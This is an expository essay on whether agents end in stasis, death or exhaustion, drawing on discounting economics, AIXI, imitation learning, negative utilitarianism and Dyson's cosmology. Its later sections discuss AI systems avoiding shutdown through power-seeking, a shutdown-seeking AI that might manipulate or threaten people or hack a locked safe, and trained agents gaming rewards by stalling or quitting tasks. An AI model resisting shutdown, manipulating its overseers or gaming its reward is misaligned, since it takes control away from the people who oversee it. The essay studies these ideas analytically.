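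### When running out means death

A cake-eater can presumably live on other food once the cake is gone. In *Proof for a Case where Discounting Advances the Doomsday*, the economist Tjalling Koopmans (1974) instead studied a population that needs a minimum amount of a limited resource to stay alive. The population stays the same size until the resource runs out, and then everyone dies.

Suppose the stock is 100 units, the population needs at least 1 unit a year, and consuming *c* units a year gives it a utility of ln *c* per year. Being dead is worth 0, and so is bare survival, because ln 1 = 0. The population could last for 100 years by consuming 1 unit a year, but its total utility would be 0. It does better by living for 50 years on 2 units a year, which gives a total of 34.7, or for 20 years on 5 units a year, which gives 32.2.

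Without discounting, the population should last longer if an extra year adds more utility than it takes from the other years. An extra year at a consumption of *c* adds ln *c*. It also takes *c* units from the other years, where each unit is worth 1/*c*, so they lose *c* × 1/*c* = 1. The population should therefore spread its resources over more years until ln *c* falls to 1. It then consumes *e* units a year (about 2.72) and dies out after 100/*e* years (about 36.8).

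Now suppose the population discounts utility at a rate *ρ*, so that utility after *t* years has a weight of exp(−*ρt*), where exp(*x*) is *e* to the power *x*. A rate of 5 per cent is equivalent to a factor of about 0.951 per year. On the best plan, a unit of the resource must be equally valuable at every date, so consumption must fall at the rate *ρ*. On the last day, the choice between stopping and living slightly longer is the same as before, because discounting reduces the gain and the sacrifice equally. Final consumption is therefore still *e*. If life lasts *T* years, consumption after *t* years is

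*c*(*t*) = exp(1 + *ρ*(*T* − *t*)).

Over the whole period this adds up to *e*(exp(*ρT*) − 1)/*ρ*, which must equal the stock of 100. Solving for *T* gives

*T* = ln(1 + 100*ρ*/*e*)/*ρ*.

| Discount rate | Consumption at the start | Consumption at the end | Years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 36.8 |
| 1% | 3.72 | 2.72 | 31.3 |
| 5% | 7.72 | 2.72 | 20.9 |
| 10% | 12.72 | 2.72 | 15.4 |

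Koopmans proved the general result for any utility function that rises with consumption at a diminishing rate and is 0 at the survival minimum. His proof also assumes that marginal utility grows without limit as consumption falls toward that minimum. The logarithm doesn't meet this condition, but he notes that changing the function very close to the minimum would satisfy it without changing the solution.

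This is about the best support that discounting gives to step 6. The population knows exactly what will happen, follows its best plan, and dies of exhaustion. But it also dies out when the discount rate is zero, so discounting only makes this happen sooner. Death is a side effect of the population's earlier consumption rather than its goal. Nor is the population moving towards a highest-ranked state, since it is best off at the start and its enjoyment falls until it dies.

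The effect of discounting can be larger if bare survival has value. Suppose we add 1 to the utility of every year of life and leave death at 0. The population then consumes the minimum and lives for the full 100 years if it doesn't discount, but lives for only 35.8 years at a discount rate of 5 per cent.

### When savings earn interest

Neither the cake nor Koopmans's resource grows when unused, and Koopmans's model has no capital that could replace the resource. In Ramsey's model, savings earn interest, and he also worked out what happens if people discount the future.

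Consumption grows over time if the discount rate is below the interest rate and shrinks if it is above. If utility is ln *c*, the growth rate of consumption is the interest rate minus the discount rate. With 4 per cent interest, a community that discounts at 3 per cent increases its consumption by 1 per cent a year. If it discounts at 5 per cent, its consumption falls by 1 per cent a year and halves about every 69 years.

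Ramsey found that a community whose discount rate is below the interest rate still goes on to Bliss. If its discount rate is above the interest rate, it uses up all its capital and borrows as much as lenders will allow, and its consumption falls towards bare subsistence. Ramsey assumed that it can borrow until it has just enough left, after paying interest, to stay alive. He set aside the possibility of suicide, so the community lives on in permanent poverty.

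He then imagined families that live forever in the same economy and discount the future at different rates. In equilibrium, every family with a discount rate below the interest rate stays at Bliss, and every family with a rate above it stays at subsistence. A small difference in patience can determine which state a family ends up in, even if the families otherwise have identical tastes.

The cake and Koopmans's resource earn no interest, so any positive discount rate exceeds the interest rate and consumption must fall. The drift towards exhaustion depends on how the discount rate compares with the interest rate, so a discount rate that ruins one agent could be harmless to another with better investments.

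### Discounting because of danger

An agent may act as if it discounts the future simply because it might die. If it survives each step with probability 0.95, its chance of being alive to enjoy a reward is multiplied by 0.95 for each step of delay. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* notes that this has the same effect on the agent's plans as geometric discounting.

The equivalence fails if the agent can change its own risk of death. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 each year it is alive, starting now, and has a 5 per cent chance of dying each year. If it has no preference for early rewards, its expected total is 1/0.05 = 20. Cutting the risk to 1 per cent raises the total to 100, so the agent would give up a lot for better protection.

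Now suppose the agent also discounts by a factor of 0.95 because it prefers early rewards. The same cut in risk then raises its expected value from about 10.3 to 16.8, a factor of 1.6 instead of 5. Discounting that comes only from danger gives an agent a reason to remove the danger, but adding a preference for early rewards weakens its motive to stay alive.

### Patient enough to stop changing plans

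As the discount factor approaches 1, Hutter's agent waits longer and longer before claiming its reward. In any finite Markov decision process, by contrast, a single policy is best for every discount factor close enough to 1. The statistician David Blackwell proved this in 1962, and such a policy is called *Blackwell optimal*.

The singer from the earlier example can sing at a gala for 10 and then earn nothing for two nights, sing at a restaurant for 6 every night, or alternate between a wedding for 9 and a café for 5. Without discounting, alternating is her best long-run plan.

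If she discounts by a factor of *γ* per night, a gala every third night is worth 10 + 10*γ*³ + 10*γ*⁶ + …, which equals 10/(1 − *γ*³). The restaurant every night is worth 6/(1 − *γ*), and alternating between the wedding and the café is worth (9 + 5*γ*)/(1 − *γ*²).

| Discount factor | Gala whenever possible | Restaurant every night | Wedding and café in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.01 | 6.67 | 9.60 |
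| 0.5 | 11.43 | 12.00 | 15.33 |
| 0.9 | 36.90 | 60.00 | 71.05 |

At 0.1 she chooses the gala, and at 0.5 and 0.9 she chooses the wedding and café. The restaurant is never her best plan. To find where she switches, we can set the values of the gala and the wedding plan equal and simplify, which gives

5*γ*³ + 14*γ*² + 4*γ* = 1.

The only solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.158. Alternating between the wedding and the café is best at every discount factor above that, so it is Blackwell optimal.

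Blackwell's theorem has a similar proof, which Grand-Clément and Petrik outline. In a finite model, the value of each stationary policy from a given state is a ratio of two polynomials in *γ*. The values of two policies are therefore either always equal or equal at only finitely many discount factors. Since there are finitely many stationary deterministic policies and finitely many states, the ranking of these policies in every state stops changing above some discount factor below 1. A policy that is best just above that point stays best as *γ* rises toward 1.

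Grand-Clément and Petrik also calculated an upper limit for this last switching point, assuming that the model's rewards and probabilities are ratios of whole numbers. Solving the model with a discount factor above that limit gives a policy that is Blackwell optimal and so also has the best long-run average. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (Pitera and Stettner, 2026) describes the same structure as a division of the discount factors from 0 to 1 into finitely many intervals, each with its own best policy. The singer example has two such intervals.

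They warn that a Blackwell-optimal policy may not exist if there are infinitely many states. Hutter's agent is an example, because the best moment to claim its reward keeps changing as the discount factor approaches 1. Its reward can take infinitely many values, which is impossible if the reward depends only on the current state and action and there are finitely many of each. The agent that earns holidays must remember spells of work of any length, which would also take infinitely many states.

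Finiteness therefore supports the argument here. If the ten-slice cake consists of 1,000 indivisible crumbs, a very patient agent has a best plan, which is to eat one crumb per period, starting immediately. Because the agent no longer has any reason to postpone eating forever, it finishes the cake after 1,000 periods, with a total utility of nearly 9.95.

Pitera and Stettner consider agents that care about both the average and the uncertainty of their total reward. If such an agent discounts future rewards, its best policy may change over time even though its situation stays the same. Later rewards have smaller weights, so gambles over them have lower stakes, and the agent gradually behaves more like one that ignores risk.

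### When the best state is too far away

Discounting can also make an agent stop too early. *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) describes an agent that can either stay where it is for a small reward at every step, or walk for *H* steps without reward to a place that gives a large reward at every step. If the large reward is 1 and the small one is *ε*, staying has the higher discounted value when *ε* is greater than *γ*ᴴ, the discount factor raised to the power *H*.

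Suppose the small reward is 0.01 and the walk takes 100 steps. With a factor of 0.95, the larger reward is discounted to 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. That is less than 0.01, so the agent stays forever with a hundredth of the reward it could have had. It sets off only if the factor is above about 0.955, or about 0.995 if the walk takes 1,000 steps. Denis calls any factor below the Blackwell threshold "myopic" and notes that researchers often use factors around 0.9 without explaining why.

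A discount factor above the threshold may not be enough if the agent calculates only approximately. In the 100-step example, walking is better than staying at a factor of 0.956, but only by about a thousandth of the highest value any plan could have. An algorithm that accepts any plan within that margin of the best could leave the agent where it is.

Hutter measures an agent's foresight by its *effective horizon*, the number of steps after which half the total weight of the future has passed. With a discount factor of 0.95, this is about 13.5 steps, which is also how long the log-utility agent takes to eat half its cake. However long the horizon is, some tasks require a longer one. For example, looking five steps ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

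He also studies discounting in which the horizon grows as the agent gets older. For example, the reward at step *k* could have weight 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)), so the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. The effective horizon at step *k* is then about *k* steps. Each weight is tied to a fixed date, so the agent doesn't change its plans as time passes. In the 100-step example, it would collect the small reward for ten steps and set off at step 11. If the walk were longer, it would leave later, but it would always leave eventually.

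An agent with a fixed discount factor might never set off for a distant best state, even if it is very patient by human standards. Ramsey gave the example of a discount rate that halves the weight of utility every hundred years. At that rate, a reward 100,000 years away, about the time light takes to cross the Milky Way, has a weight of 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰, where 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is a number with 302 digits. The agent would accept almost any small improvement nearby instead, unless the distant reward were unimaginably large.

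No single discount rate therefore makes all six steps work for every agent. A high rate helps step 4 only if the best state is close at hand, as the gala is. If that state is far away, a high rate leads the agent to settle somewhere worse, which is stasis without the highest utility. A high rate also supports the claim that agents exhaust their resources, especially if saving earns little. A low rate lets an agent travel to a distant best state, but it also gives the agent reason to save on the way and to protect itself once it arrives. An agent that doesn't discount may have no best plan if it has infinitely many states or endless time.

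## When is death the best outcome for an agent?

Death is the best outcome for an agent when it values being dead more than any life it could have. Its utility function can have a maximum whether or not death is the best outcome. Designers sometimes set the value of death without noticing.

### A reward of zero forever

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter study AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate. At each step, the agent acts and then receives an observation and a reward. One way to model its death is as a state it can never leave, in which its reward is always 0.

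Another way to define death is as the end of observations. AIXI predicts its next observation by weighing programs that might be producing its experiences. Some of these programs run forever without producing anything more, so the probabilities of all possible next observations can add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.95, we can read the missing 0.05 as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die.

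Martin, Everitt and Hutter prove that the two models lead to the same behaviour. The agent calculates the value of an action by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding the products. Missing probability adds nothing to this sum, and neither does a 0.05 chance of a state worth 0. The agent therefore values death at 0 even if its designers never mentioned death.

Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can live forever with a reward of 0.1 per step. That life is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, which is better than death. If the designers subtract 0.2 from every reward, the agent gets −0.1 per step, its life is worth −1, and it prefers to die. It still ranks endless lives in the same order, because each has lost the same amount.

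The change matters only because the value of death stays fixed. If the designers treat death as an ordinary state and subtract 0.2 from its reward too, the agent still prefers to live.

| | Endless life | Death with a fixed reward of 0 | Death with a reward that shifts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After subtracting 0.2 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

More generally, suppose an agent knows how its environment works. If its rewards lie between 0 and 1, it will never choose certain, immediate death when it has an option worth more than 0. If its rewards are all negative, it will choose certain death as soon as it can. Shifting the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 can turn a self-preserving agent into one that seeks death, because even receiving the highest reward forever would then be no better than being dead.

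An agent with positive rewards may still take deadly risks. At a discount factor of 0.9, a life with a reward of 0.5 per step is worth 5. If death is worth 0, a gamble with equal chances of that life and immediate death is worth 2.5. The agent would take this gamble rather than live safely on 0.1 per step, which is worth only 1.

When rewards can be positive or negative, whether death is the best outcome also depends on how patient the agent is. Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 per step for a while and then 1 per step forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, it prefers to live if the bad period lasts at most six steps. With a factor of 0.99, the limit rises to 68 steps.

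An agent that has to learn about its environment can't learn from its own death. Suppose it starts out thinking that its world is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 10 per cent risk of death at every step. If it is still alive after 20 steps, it gives the dangerous world only about an 11 per cent chance, even if that is the world it lives in. Martin, Everitt and Hutter show that AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying approaches zero in much the same way. But AIXI may still believe that it would die if it did something it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff.

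### Where to put the zero

Adding a constant to every utility usually doesn't change an agent's choices. But if an agent sums utility over its life, a longer life includes the constant more times.

The blog post *Aggregating utility across time* compares a life of eleven stages worth 1 each with a life of one stage worth 10. The long life is better, by 11 to 10. If we subtract 2 from every stage, the short life is better, by 8 to −11. The zero point is therefore part of the agent's preferences, because it is the level at which an extra stage of life is neither better nor worse than no extra stage.

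Using the average instead of the total would avoid this problem but cause others. If someone has had six stages worth 10 each, adding a miserable stage worth −5 reduces the average to about 7.9. Adding three tolerable stages worth 3 each reduces it to about 7.7, so the miserable stage counts as the better addition.

The post's solution is to rank whole lives directly, without assuming that a life's value is the sum of the values of its stages. Death then has no separate value. An agent prefers to die early only if it ranks some history in which it dies early above every longer history available to it.

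An agent may also value what happens after it dies, whereas AIXI values only the rewards it receives itself. Suppose a caretaker robot values each year that a museum stays open at 1, whether or not the robot still exists. If it could save the museum from a fire only by destroying itself, and the museum would then stay open for another 100 years, doing so would be worth 100. The robot doesn't value death for its own sake, and putting out the fire and surviving would be worth the same.

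### Trained agents that end things early

Researchers have seen the effects of a fixed zero in trained agents. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied imitation learning, in which a program learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. In the methods they examined, a second program estimates the probability *D* that an action came from the expert rather than the learner, and the learner's reward for the action increases with *D*.

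Two common formulas for the reward are −ln(1 − *D*), which is never negative, and ln *D*, which is never positive. If *D* is 0.5, the learner gains 0.69 per step under the first formula and loses 0.69 under the second. Under both, it gets 0 after the task ends, because the software implicitly assigns that reward to the final state.

Positive rewards give the learner a reason to delay finishing. In one example, the expert goes from a starting point to a halfway point and then to the goal. The learner can go back from the halfway point to the start and repeat the first move. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the rewards that Kostrikov and colleagues calculate, this detour has a return of about 1.06, compared with 0.77 for the expert's route. In an experiment with a simulated robot arm on reaching and block-pushing tasks, a learner with positive rewards failed completely despite 600 demonstrations.

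Positive rewards can also make a learner look more skilled than it is. In a simulation called Hopper, a robot has to hop along without falling. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed *D* at 0.5 for every action, so the rewards contained no information about the expert. The learner still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, because it earned more reward the longer it stayed upright.

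Negative rewards have the opposite effect. The learner ends the task as soon as possible to avoid further losses, which *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls *termination bias*. This can also happen with a formula that allows both positive and negative rewards. Early in training, the second program can easily distinguish the learner from the expert, so most rewards are negative and the learner often ends the task early.

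To solve this, Kostrikov and colleagues also learned a reward for the final state, based on whether the expert ended up there too. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned its tasks. According to the 2020 paper, the method can still fail if a task can end in several ways and only some of them count as success.

These programs had no concept of death, and the simulation restarted after each attempt. They quit early because of how their rewards added up, and the researchers could change this behavior by giving the ending a different value.

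### When starvation costs nothing

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* tests a similar effect in an agent that must find food. The agent lives on a 5 × 5 grid with food in two opposite corners. It stores up to 30 units of energy, uses 1 per step, gains 15 from a meal and dies when it reaches 0.

The agent tries to minimize its *expected free energy*, which rises when it expects to enter states it doesn't prefer or to remain uncertain about its surroundings. If its preference for death has a weight of *P*, compared with 1 for other states, each step it spends dead adds −ln *P* to its expected free energy. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, being dead forever adds 100 times as much. The study compares three values of *P*.

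| Total cost of death | Implied weight *P* | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Often ranks near-starvation above a full store |
| 100 | 0.37 | Avoids death and explores |
| 1,382 | 0.000001 | Lives much longer but explores little |

When death carries no penalty, the agent can be better off with almost no energy than with a full store. This happens at inverse temperatures up to about 2.5. The higher this setting, the more consistently the agent chooses the action that looks best. A likely explanation is that living carries a penalty in this model. The food sources are in different corners, so the agent can't observe both at once and is always uncertain about at least one.

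The researchers set the penalty for death at 100 in their main experiments because this produced an agent that both survived and explored, although the preferences they had given the agent imply a penalty of 1,382. With the penalty at 100, the agent lived for an average of 539 steps at an inverse temperature of 0.5 and 4,883 steps at 10. How strongly the agent avoided death therefore depended partly on the researchers' choice, not only on its other preferences.

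### Freud's death drive

In *Beyond the Pleasure Principle* (1920), Sigmund Freud suggested that living things have a drive to return to the lifeless state they came from, and concluded that "the aim of all life is death". On this view, the urge to stay alive only ensures that an organism dies in its own way rather than by accident.

Freud thought that the mind tries to keep its level of excitement as low as possible, or at least constant. If the lowest level is best, death seems to be the highest-ranked state, because a dead mind has no excitement.

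But keeping something low is different from keeping it constant. A healthy human body stays at about 37°C and shivers if it gets colder, whereas a body that minimized its temperature would let itself cool. Freud later accepted that some kinds of tension are pleasant, so the least excited state need not be the best one. He also described his argument as speculation and set the death drive against a drive towards life. Life began in lifeless matter, but this doesn't show that living things want to return to that state.

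Living things tend to die unless they act to prevent it. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) describes death as a state toward which embodied agents drift unless they keep working against it. This drift comes from physical wear and doesn't depend on what the agents want. In the paper's account, the drift gives agents a reason to look after themselves.

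### The dark room

Friston's reply to the dark-room problem was that a creature that expects a varied world will find the room surprising. The surprise of a sensation with probability *p* is −ln *p*. If a creature expects light 90 per cent of the time and darkness 10 per cent, its surprise is about 0.11 in the light and 2.30 in the dark, so it should leave the room.

This reply works only if the creature doesn't get used to the dark too quickly. Suppose it bases its expectations on ten past moments, nine light and one dark. After eight more moments in the dark, it has experienced nine of each, so darkness is no more surprising than light.

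Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, notes that models of this kind usually keep the agent's basic expectations fixed while it decides what to do. These expectations include normal conditions inside the body, so starving in a dark room would be surprising however familiar the room became. The agents also value information, and a dark room soon provides nothing new.

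With this reply, a theorist could explain a creature that leaves the room, one that stays, or one that starves, just by choosing suitable expectations for it. To predict which will happen, we need independent evidence about what the creature expects. The reply is enough to answer the claim that every surprise-minimizing agent must end up in a dark room, but it doesn't show that none will.

Kiefer raises a related problem for agents that try to maximize the variety of their future actions and states. Models of these agents treat death as a state with no variety, so the agents avoid it. But the matter in a real organism can be arranged in many more ways after it dies and decays than while it is alive. Kiefer argues that death should therefore attract such agents unless the model separates the agent from its surroundings and rewards the variety available to a living agent. As with AIXI, the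 result depends on how the model represents death.

### The empty world

Negative utilitarianism is the view that morality is about reducing suffering rather than increasing happiness. Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that relieving suffering is more urgent than making happy people happier. In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that a ruler who could painlessly destroy the human race would then have a duty to do so, because nobody would be left to suffer.

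In the view's strictest form, a world's value is minus the amount of suffering in it, so an empty world is worth 0 and no world can be worth more. This resembles the case of an AIXI agent with rewards between −1 and 0, for which death is at least as good as any life.

But a world full of happy people who never suffer is also worth 0, so an empty world is only tied for best, and a defender of the view could aim for the happy world instead. This reply is weaker in practice because some suffering seems unavoidable in any populated world that people could create, and even a tiny amount would make that world worse than an empty one.

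Other replies change the theory. We could count suffering more heavily than happiness without ignoring happiness. If a typical life contains 30 units of happiness and 1 unit of suffering, it has positive value as long as a unit of suffering counts for less than 30 units of happiness. We could also count people's frustrated wishes as bad, including the wish to go on living. This gives a reason not to kill anyone, but a world where nobody had ever existed might still rank highest.

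Popper's principle can also be a guide for governments rather than a complete theory of value. A government could prioritize relieving pain without ranking every possible world by its suffering.

Simon Knutsson replies in *The World Destruction Argument* (2019) that ordinary utilitarianism has a similar problem. If the total of happiness minus suffering is all that matters, it could be right to kill everyone and replace them with happier beings. This doesn't make Smart's conclusion more acceptable, but it means the objection isn't a clear reason to prefer ordinary utilitarianism. In a finite universe, both theories could have a highest-ranked world, though that world might be crowded under ordinary utilitarianism and empty under the other theory.

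### Do most goals favour survival?

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) argues that for most reward functions, the best policy avoids being shut down. Suppose an agent cares only about its long-run average reward and can choose any one of ten states to stay in forever, one of which is being shut down. If we assign ten different rewards to the states in every possible order, shutdown gets the highest reward in only a tenth of the cases.

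Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this for finite Markov decision processes. They compare all the ways of rearranging the same rewards among the states. If an agent can avoid shutdown and has at least two other states it could stay in, more of these arrangements favour avoiding shutdown than choosing it. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who is about to be caught can reach only one "game over" state by dying immediately, but thousands of other outcomes by escaping.

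Having more options also makes an agent better off on average. In the earlier example with two rooms, suppose the reward for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent averages 1/2 per step, because it has only one state. An agent in the right room can stay in the better of two states, so it averages 2/3. An agent in the left room can't stay in the upper state, so it averages about 0.59 with a discount factor of 0.9.

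In this model, shutdown has its own reward, like any other state. Adding the same number to all the rewards therefore doesn't change the agent's preferences, unlike in AIXI. If death instead had a fixed reward of 0 and every living state had a negative reward, the agent would favour death however the negative rewards were rearranged.

The theorem also doesn't show that agents keep moving. It counts against staying in any particular state, such as one spot in the middle of a room, as much as it counts against shutdown. The agent with ten states to choose from still ends up staying in one of them, though usually not the one in which it is shut down. The result therefore fits better with the claim that some agents end in stasis than with the claim that they end in death.

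*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) extends the argument to agents whose training leaves their goals partly undetermined. If a goal makes shutdown best in a new situation, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for any one of *n* states that the agent could keep visiting produces a goal that favours avoiding shutdown. Under simplifying assumptions, at least *n* out of every *n* + 1 goals compatible with the training therefore favour avoiding shutdown, which is at least 90 per cent when there are nine such states.

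### What counting goals leaves out

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearranged versions of them. Suppose an agent in the two-room example values shutdown at 3, each of the two states in the left room at 2, and each state in the right room at 1. It will shut down, even if most ways of rearranging these numbers would lead it to do something else.

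It also doesn't show that the agent could easily have had different values. Thorstad gives the analogy of someone who could either help an old woman across the street or rob her. We could swap the values that person gives to the two actions and add many other crimes as options. That possibility doesn't make the person more likely to have become a criminal, because upbringing and moral learning don't assign values at random. Similarly, training may make some goals much more likely than others. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some arrangements of rewards may be more likely than others in practice.

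Thorstad also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. In each state, the agent might do something like count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most arrangements of rewards favour entering it, so we could make agents harmless just by giving them the option. If that seems too easy, it is presumably because a sensible agent would value all the states in Dreamland about equally, however many there were. But then counting states is a poor way to predict whether an agent will enter Dreamland or avoid shutdown.

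The count also depends on how finely we describe the world. An agent's parts can probably be arranged in far more ways when it is broken than when it works. If we counted each arrangement as a separate state, most reward assignments might favour being broken. The theorem is mathematically sound, but to predict whether a real agent would avoid death, we need evidence about how it got its goals.

### Agents designed to seek shutdown

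*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes deliberately making shutdown the best outcome, by building an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down and then putting obstacles in its way. For example, its designers could lock the shutdown button in a safe and offer to open it once the AI has done some useful work. If the AI learned to hack the safe, it would shut itself down instead of using that ability against people.

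This goal also avoids the problem of the agent that keeps counting its ten paperclips, because an AI that has shut down can't keep checking whether it succeeded. It might still take extreme precautions before shutting down if it predicted that people might stop it or turn it back on.

A common objection is that such an AI would manipulate or threaten people to get them to shut it down. Goldstein and Robinson reply that designers could make bad behaviour a less effective way for the AI to get shut down. For example, the designers might respond to it by gradually reducing the AI's computing power, leaving the AI almost shut down but unable to speed up the process. This could work against a weak system, but it assumes that the designers can notice the manipulation and still control the AI's computing power.

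Whether a machine seeks or avoids shutdown depends on how the utility of shutdown compares with the utility of the outcomes it can reach by staying on. Suppose the best of those outcomes has utility 10. The machine will try to stay on if shutdown has utility 9 and to switch off if shutdown has utility 11. Its utility function has a maximum in both cases. Now suppose the outcomes of staying on can get ever closer to 10 without reaching it. If shutdown has utility 9, no outcome is best, but the machine still has no reason to shut down, because it can reach outcomes with utility above 9 by staying on.

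## Do finite resources mean that an agent must run out?

An agent with finite resources must run out if existing uses at least a fixed amount each year and nothing replaces it. An agent might last forever if it can replace what it uses, wait without using anything, or keep reducing what it needs.

### A limit on the number of steps

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) proves a limit on how many steps a software agent can take within a budget. Suppose the agent starts with a budget *R*, every step uses at least *c* > 0, and nothing refills the budget. After *N* steps, it has at most *R* − *Nc* left. Since the remaining budget cannot be negative, *N* is at most *R*/*c*. For example, an agent with 1,000 units that uses at least 2 per step can take at most 500 steps.

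The proof makes no assumptions about the agent's goals, so the limit holds whatever the agent wants and whether or not there is a highest-ranked state. If the proof's assumptions are true, finite resources imply that activity must end, and steps 2 to 5 of the argument aren't needed.

Banu lists three ways around the limit:

- The budget may regenerate, as a farmer's grain does each summer.
- Some steps may be free because they change nothing, such as leaving a book on a shelf.
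- The agent may go around a cycle that uses nothing, as a pendulum would without friction.

Partial regeneration only delays the point at which an agent runs out. An agent that starts with 1,000 units and uses 2 per step lasts 500 steps. If it recovers 90 per cent of what it uses, it can use 10,000 units in total and lasts 5,000 steps. It can go on forever only if it recovers everything it uses or has a lasting supply of new resources.

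Being able to wait without using any units matters more for step 6. The limit applies to steps, not years, so an agent with this ability could take 499 steps and then stay as it is with 2 units left. It would be in stasis but not exhausted. People can't do this, because they burn energy even if they lie in bed all day.

An agent could also get around the limit if each step used fewer resources than the one before. If its steps use 500 units, then 250, then 125 and so on, it never uses up its whole 1,000. Banu's assumption of a fixed minimum rules this out, but some economists and physicists have argued that something like it is possible.

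### Replacing a resource with machines

Koopmans's population died when its resource ran out because it had nothing to use instead. Solow (1973), in *Intergenerational equity and exhaustible resources*, considered an economy that can build machines to make up for a dwindling resource. According to Hamilton (1995), Solow proved that such an economy can keep its consumption constant forever, and Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal later developed the result. The proof assumes the Cobb–Douglas formula for production, with output responding more strongly to capital than to the resource.

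For example, suppose an economy's yearly output is the square root of its capital multiplied by the fourth root of the oil it uses that year. A 1 per cent increase in capital then raises output by about 0.5 per cent, and a 1 per cent increase in oil use by about 0.25 per cent. The economy starts with 100 units of capital and 40 units of oil. If it uses 1 unit of oil a year and adds no capital, its yearly output stays at 10 until the oil runs out after 40 years.

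Now suppose it invests a quarter of its output and consumes the rest. As its capital grows, it needs less oil to produce the same output.

| Year | Capital | Oil used per year | Oil left | Consumption per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 40 | 7.5 |
| 40 | 200 | 0.25 | 20 | 7.5 |
| 360 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 4 | 7.5 |
| 3,960 | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.4 | 7.5 |

The oil never runs out and consumption never falls. The quarter that the economy invests exactly equals the income from the oil. Hamilton calls investing this income the Hartwick rule, after the economist John Hartwick, who published it in 1977.

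The plan fails if output responds no more strongly to capital than to oil. If output depended on the fourth root of each, doubling the capital would only halve the oil needed. Oil use would then fall so slowly that total use would eventually exceed any finite stock.

The result also depends on how easily capital can replace the resource. Economists measure this by the *elasticity of substitution*, the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of capital to resource when the resource's relative price rises by 1 per cent. The Cobb–Douglas formula has an elasticity of 1. Sinn (1981) notes that permanent constant consumption is also possible if the elasticity is greater than 1. If it is always below 1 by at least some fixed margin, each unit of the resource can yield only a limited amount of output, however much capital there is. A bakery can buy more ovens, but each loaf still needs flour.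 Cass and Mitra (1991), in *Indefinitely Sustained Consumption Despite Exhaustible Natural Resources*, use a general condition on how well capital can substitute for the resource instead of a particular formula.

Machines also wear out. Cheviakov and Hartwick (2009) find that a constant rate of decay in capital undermines the result. In the example, if 2 per cent of the capital wore out each year, an economy with 500 units would have to spend its entire output of 10 on replacements. An economy with more capital would need even more upkeep, and one with less would use oil too fast.

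Even without wear, the example requires output per unit of oil to rise without limit. By year 3,960, each unit of oil yields 10,000 times as much as it did at the start. If every loaf of bread takes at least some fixed amount of energy to bake, this cannot continue, and a limit like Banu's applies to loaves.

### Dyson's hibernating life

The physicist Freeman Dyson argued that thinking might need less and less energy. In *Time without end* (1979), he assumed that consciousness depends on a brain's structure rather than its material, so life could move into colder and colder bodies. He also assumed that a copy of a creature at half the temperature would have the same experiences at half the speed.

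The colder creature uses a quarter of the power because its thoughts come half as often and each one takes half as much energy. If life could keep cooling, the energy per thought would shrink towards zero.

Slowing down isn't enough, because a creature must get rid of its waste heat. The heat it produces falls with the square of its temperature, but the most it can radiate falls with the cube. At half the temperature, it makes a quarter of the heat but can radiate at most an eighth as much. Below some temperature, it would produce heat faster than it could radiate it, so it has a minimum rate of energy use and eventually runs out.

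Dyson's solution was hibernation. Life would be active for short periods and then shut down while its radiator continued to shed heat. In his main example, both its temperature and the fraction of time it is awake fall in proportion to *t*^(−3/8), where *t* is the age of the universe. Its total experience then grows as the fourth root of *t*. The total doubles only each time the universe becomes 16 times older, but it grows without limit.

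The total energy is finite because the *n*th unit of experience uses an amount proportional to 1/*n*^1.5. If the first unit uses 1, the next three use about 0.35, 0.19 and 0.13, and the infinite series adds up to about 2.61. Dyson calculated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could live forever on about as much energy as the Sun radiates in eight hours.

Dyson worried more about memory. A digital memory built from finitely many atoms has a finite capacity, so an immortal society would eventually have to erase old memories to make room for new ones. He suggested storing information in quantities such as the angle between two stars. As the stars move apart, a society could measure the angle to more digits, although the capacity would grow only with the logarithm of time.

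### Krauss and Starkman's objections

*Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), by the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman, argues that no civilization can last forever. Its clearest objection is that constant dark energy sets a minimum temperature. Dark energy fills space with faint radiation at about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero, and life could stay colder than that only by running refrigerators, which use energy. Each unit of experience, as Dyson defines it, would then need at least a fixed amount of energy, so Banu's limit would apply.

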